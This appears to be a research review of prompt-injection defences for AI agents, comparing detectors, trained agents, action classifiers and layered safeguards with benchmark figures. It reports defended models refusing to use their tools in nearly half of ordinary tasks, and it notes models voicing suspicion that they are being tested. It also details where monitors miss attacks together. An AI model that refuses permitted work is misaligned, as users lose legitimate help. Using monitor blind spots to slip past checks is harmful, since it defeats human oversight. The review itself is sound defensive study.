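Companies are hard to compare because they publish different kinds of results. VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures around the time of GPT-5.2 and found that only one gave success rates over repeated attempts, or with safeguards on and off. Repeated attempts can greatly increase an attacker's success. In one outside test of GPT-5.2, the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several exchanges. OpenAI has since published results over repeated attempts for GPT-Red.

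Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, more often voice suspicion that they are being tested than other recent Claude models do, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. An agent that recognises that a shop is artificial might be unusually careful there, but less careful when it meets a more convincing attack on a real site.

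## Detectors and trained agents compared and combined

Most studies test either a detector or a trained agent, and each uses its own models and attacks, so their results can't show which works better. In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested both on one small open model, Qwen3-8B. They also tested a defence that only changes the prompt, and training against a fixed attacker. Their agents call software tools and don't browse, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about web agents.

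### One model with four defences

AgentSafeEvo co-trains an agent with an attacker that writes whole tasks, including the user's request, the tools' descriptions and the text the tools return. The agent earns +1 or −1 for safety and another +1 or −1 for meeting the legitimate part of the request. The attacker earns the negative of the agent's average reward. In the fixed-attacker version, the attacker never learns. The prompt-based defence, Spotlighting, marks tool outputs as untrusted. The detector, PromptGuard-2, removes any output it flags.

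The attack figures in the table come from AgentDojo. The last two columns give scores on attack-free benchmarks of planning and of chained tool use.

| Defence | Attack success | Attacked completion | Planning | Chained tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 53.6% | 30.3% | 21.8% |
| Spotlighting | 19.3% | 57.8% | 32.1% | 25.8% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 16.4% | 47.4% | 31.1% | 23.1% |
| Training, fixed attacker | 6.7% | 61.4% | 30.9% | 39.4% |
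| Co-training | 6.2% | 66.5% | 43.7% | 48.0% |

The detector stopped about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the agent also finished fewer of its users' tasks. Co-training and training against a fixed attacker both reduced successful attacks and helped the agent finish more tasks. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the agent was hardly safer after co-training than after training against a fixed attacker. The gap was wider on Agent-SafetyBench, where attack success was 17.8% after co-training and 31.0% after training against the fixed attacker.

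The comparison favours the agents, because they trained on thousands of attacked tasks while PromptGuard-2 received no extra training. A fairer comparison would have used a detector trained on the same tasks. The co-trained agent also remains vulnerable to a strong attacker. The final AgentSafeEvo attacker succeeded against it in 49.8% of cases, down from 92.6% against the untrained model.

### Whether training costs the agent its skill

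WARD's developers worried that safety training would make an agent less skilled, but AgentSafeEvo's agent became more skilled, probably because it practised so many tasks during training. Ordinary task practice also explains ARLAS's gains on pages without attacks.

The best evidence that defence training can reduce task completion comes from *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026). Li and Zhao gave 97 AgentDojo tasks to small models trained with StruQ or SecAlign. The tasks included no real attacks, but about 30% of tool outputs contained added attack-like phrases. SecAlign cut completion from 86.6% to 63.9% for Llama 3 8B, and from 50.5% to 1.0% for Mistral 7B.

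Many runs went wrong at the first step, before the agent had read any outside content. The SecAlign models refused to use their tools in 46% to 47% of tasks, and the StruQ models produced malformed actions in about 70%. The surrounding software treats a refusal as a temporary error and retries, so an agent that keeps refusing uses up its ten steps.

The completion rate seems to count any run that stopped in time, whether or not its answer was right. For every model, the completion and timeout rates add up to exactly 100%, which would otherwise mean that no run ever ended early with a wrong answer. Severe damage isn't inevitable, since Meta SecAlign, which uses a slightly newer Llama, had a completion rate of 85.6%.

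A change within one training method can still improve safety while reducing skill. AgentSafeEvo gives extra weight to tasks on which the agent's reward varies between runs, because the agent learns most from those. When Wang and colleagues applied this weighting only to the attacker's training, attack success on Agent-SafetyBench fell further, from 17.8% to 14.1%, but the planning score dropped from 44% to 29%. A developer who chose the version with the lowest attack success would have lost the entire planning gain.

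### Tasks that require outside instructions

An agent can look safe on many benchmarks by ignoring every instruction it reads. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 tasks that such an agent fails. The tasks cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, and take about seven steps on average. Each task requires the agent to revise its plan as it goes and to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before checkout. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan.

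Li and colleagues then ran ten defences on these tasks, with 560 attack cases. The table shows some of the results. All rows except the last use GPT-4o.

| Defence | Clean completion | Attacked completion | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard-2, a detector | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard, a detector | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, limits based on a plan that can change | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
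| CaMeL, a plan fixed in advance | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B, a trained model | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

PIGuard's low attack success rate is of little use because it flagged so many helpful instructions that the agent could hardly work. PromptGuard-2 did not impair the agent when there was no attack, but during attacks it discarded the whole tool output, including the information the agent needed, and more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded.

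Defences that limit the agent's actions also did badly here. CaMeL's plan can't respond to what the agent finds. Its score of zero may be partly unfair, since *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark, left CaMeL out of its tests on these tasks because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks. But *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most of them also can't support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads along the way.

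Li and colleagues consider training the most practical of these approaches. However, Llama 3.3 70B completed only 10% of the clean tasks without Meta SecAlign and 55% with it. Clean tasks contain no attacks, so resistance to injections can't explain the rise, and the two models must differ in some other way. The attacks also all used the same well-known template.

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) compared a detector and two kinds of training on the same model, Gemma 4 12B. SecAlign++ is the training method behind Meta SecAlign. These are the AgentDyn results.

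| Defence | Clean completion | Attacked completion | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 60.0% | 34.1% | 37.9% |
| SecAlign++ | 45.6% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 60.0% | 55.5% | 1.6% |

SecAlign++ stopped almost every attack but lowered the agent's task completion rate without attacks by 16 percentage points. When a user wanted to change a password, for example, the original model looked up the verification code with its tools and finished the job, while a defended model stopped and asked the user for the code. Dhouib and colleagues suggest that the training kept penalising the agent for obeying text in tool outputs and seldom rewarded it for acting on legitimate guidance there. The effect on completion depends on the task, since SecAlign++ raised the same model's score on a set of office tasks from 56% to 66%.

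RAISED avoids most of the loss by giving the agent a different target. A frozen copy of the model writes tasks, many of which require it to act on guidance from a tool, and then solves them. It also writes injections for the tool outputs. The agent then reads either the clean or the attacked version of each run and learns to predict the same next words that the frozen copy predicted on the clean one. Training minimises

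$$\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\left(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\right)$$

where $q_i$ is the frozen copy's set of probabilities for word fragment $i$, $h'_i$ is the clean or attacked text before it, and $p_\theta$ gives the agent's own probabilities. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two sets are, and it reaches zero when they match. The agent therefore learns to behave as if the injection were absent, much as in DMAST's middle stage, and has no reason to distrust the rest of the tool's output. Dhouib and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, so the 1.6% is weak evidence about an adaptive attacker.

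### What happens after an alarm

PromptGuard-2's low task completion under attack is partly caused by the software around it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gentler response in the company's coding agent, which, as with DeAction, can try again after a blocked action. A false alarm then usually leads to one retry instead of a failed task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the software stops the agent and asks a person. Chrome's critic also sends its objections back to the agent, which makes a new plan and can return control to the user if it keeps failing.

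A retry helps only if the agent then does what the user asked. An agent that has already followed an injection still has the injected text in its context and may try to reach the attacker's goal another way. A detector that lets the task continue therefore relies on the agent to resist the injection and finish the task.

### Repair and inspection

A detector is usually faster to repair than a trained agent. OpenAI improved its Operator monitor within a day without changing the agent. Quick repairs can be risky, though. Retraining WARD stopped the new notices but also made it flag many harmless ones.

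Retraining an agent needn't take long either. RAISED trains a small set of added weights in 313 steps. Checking that the agent hasn't lost skills takes longer. A company that builds on somebody else's model may be unable to retrain it at all, whereas OpenAI controls both the model and the browser, so it can send a hardened agent to every Atlas user. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company adds each attack that succeeds against a current model to a library, which it uses both to update its deployed safeguards and to train later models.

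Detectors are also easier to inspect than trained agents. A developer can run one on saved pages, count its false alarms and read its reasons. When Anthropic examined its action classifier's misses, it found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A developer can test an agent's resistance only by having it carry out tasks, and a completed task doesn't show whether the agent detected the injection or avoided it by chance. But readable reasons don't guarantee the right action, since some RETA agents described an instruction as untrustworthy and then obeyed it.

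### How often two layers fail together

Since each defence has different strengths, a developer might use both. Suppose a detector misses 10% of attacks and the agent obeys 10%. The share that gets past both is

detector's miss rate × share of the missed attacks that the agent obeys

If the failures are independent, the agent obeys 10% of the missed attacks and 1% get through. If both fail on exactly the same attacks, the agent obeys all of them and 10% get through, so the second layer adds nothing. For cases in between, let $\varphi$ be the correlation between the two failures. With failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$,

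$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With both rates at 10%, this equals $0.01 + 0.09\varphi$. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the leak, to 1.9%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often guards that check an agent's actions miss the same ones. The test set had 560 actions that a guard should block. Two judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5% of them. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Yang then paired one of the judges with 174 fixed text-matching rules. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, and the rules and the judge both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

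Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P(\text{all fail})}{\ln g}$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The two Claude judges were worth about 1.3 layers, and the rules with one judge about 2. Choosing a judge from another company helped little, since pairs that included a DeepSeek model were worth only 1.3 to 1.4. Some actions are simply hard for every language model to judge, which explains between 32% and 62% of the excess overlap, depending on how Yang measures difficulty.

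Rules can miss a lot even when their errors are independent of a judge's. On a set of cloud-computing actions that they weren't written for, the rules missed 53%, so they would let through about half of whatever an independent judge missed. Yang also found that extra rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through, so a repair can improve one layer without improving the whole defence. None of these tests used adaptive attacks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matches.

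*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a different kind of mechanism protected better than adding more models. Several model-based defences together made leaks much less severe but didn't prevent them, while a fixed filter on the model's output stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks. Filtering output is much easier than judging clicks on a web page when the information that must not leak is known in advance.

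These studies don't pair a detector with an agent trained to resist injections, but the two could easily share weaknesses. AgentSafeEvo's attacker trained only against Qwen3-8B, yet the training also raised its success rate from 43.7% to 80.7% against Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.3% to 22.5% against GPT-5. Shared training data is another likely cause of shared weaknesses, since an attack missing from Anthropic's library would be new to both the model and the safeguards.

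Anthropic's browser tests come closest to measuring the overlap for a trained agent. In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 with an attacker that combined known techniques. Attack success was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved detectors, so about one in six of the attacks that worked on the model also got past the full system. On a later test, with stronger attacks from professional testers, the rates were 17.6% and 16.7%, so about 95% of the successful attacks also got past the full system. The two tests used different settings and graders, but the detectors added little against the stronger attacks. These detectors only warn the model, so some attacks may have succeeded despite a warning.

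### How Anthropic and Google combine the layers

Both companies now use every kind of defence in their browser agents. The table draws on Anthropic's announcement, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* and Parker's account of Chrome.

| Layer | Claude in Chrome | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Practice against a growing library of attacks | Practice against known attacks |
| Checks on what the agent reads | Detectors that warn the model | A detector that blocks actions based on a flagged page |
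| Checks on what the agent does | A classifier that compares each action with the user's request | A critic that does the same from a summary of the action |
| Limits on sites | Blocked categories, and lists that a company's administrator can set | Only sites relevant to the task |
| User confirmation | Before high-risk steps such as downloads, and before visits to financial sites | Before banking and medical sites, password sign-ins, purchases and messages |

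The companies use each layer for a different purpose. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse malicious instructions even when they look official or urgent. Its detectors prompt the model to treat a page with suspicion, and its action classifier replaces a person who would otherwise approve each step. Google uses the critic to guard against hijacked goals and data theft, and uses the site limits to contain a hijacked agent. It intends confirmations to catch the model's mistakes as well as attacks.

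Google's site limits let the agent read some sites and also click and type on others. A component that never sees untrusted page text decides which sites qualify. The first release tracked only the sites where the agent could click and type. When the model writes a web address itself, a fixed check also allows only known public addresses, because an address can carry stolen data. Unlike Prismata, these limits don't separate parts of a single page, so Chrome relies on its other layers within a page.

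Anthropic reports that, with all its defence layers on, no attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and the attack success rate against Fable 5 was 0.3%. Both its detectors and its models had improved since Opus 4.5, and the action classifier was new, so the figures don't show how much each layer contributed. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) restates Google's design but gives no attack success rates.

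Anthropic argues that the protection from its detectors and action classifier compounds because the classifier can't see the text that deceived the agent. In the coding agent, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so a hijacked agent can't use them to get an action approved. In the browser, however, Anthropic says the classifier can see the latest screenshot. An injection visible on the page could reach both the agent and the classifier, which makes independent failures less likely there.

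User confirmation is the layer that differs most from a language model, but people approve too readily. Users of the coding agent accept 93% of its requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers caught 143 of these commands. The classifier blocked 937, including 800 that testers had approved, so the testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. Both browser agents keep confirmation for a few high-risk steps, and people may pay more attention to a request they rarely see.
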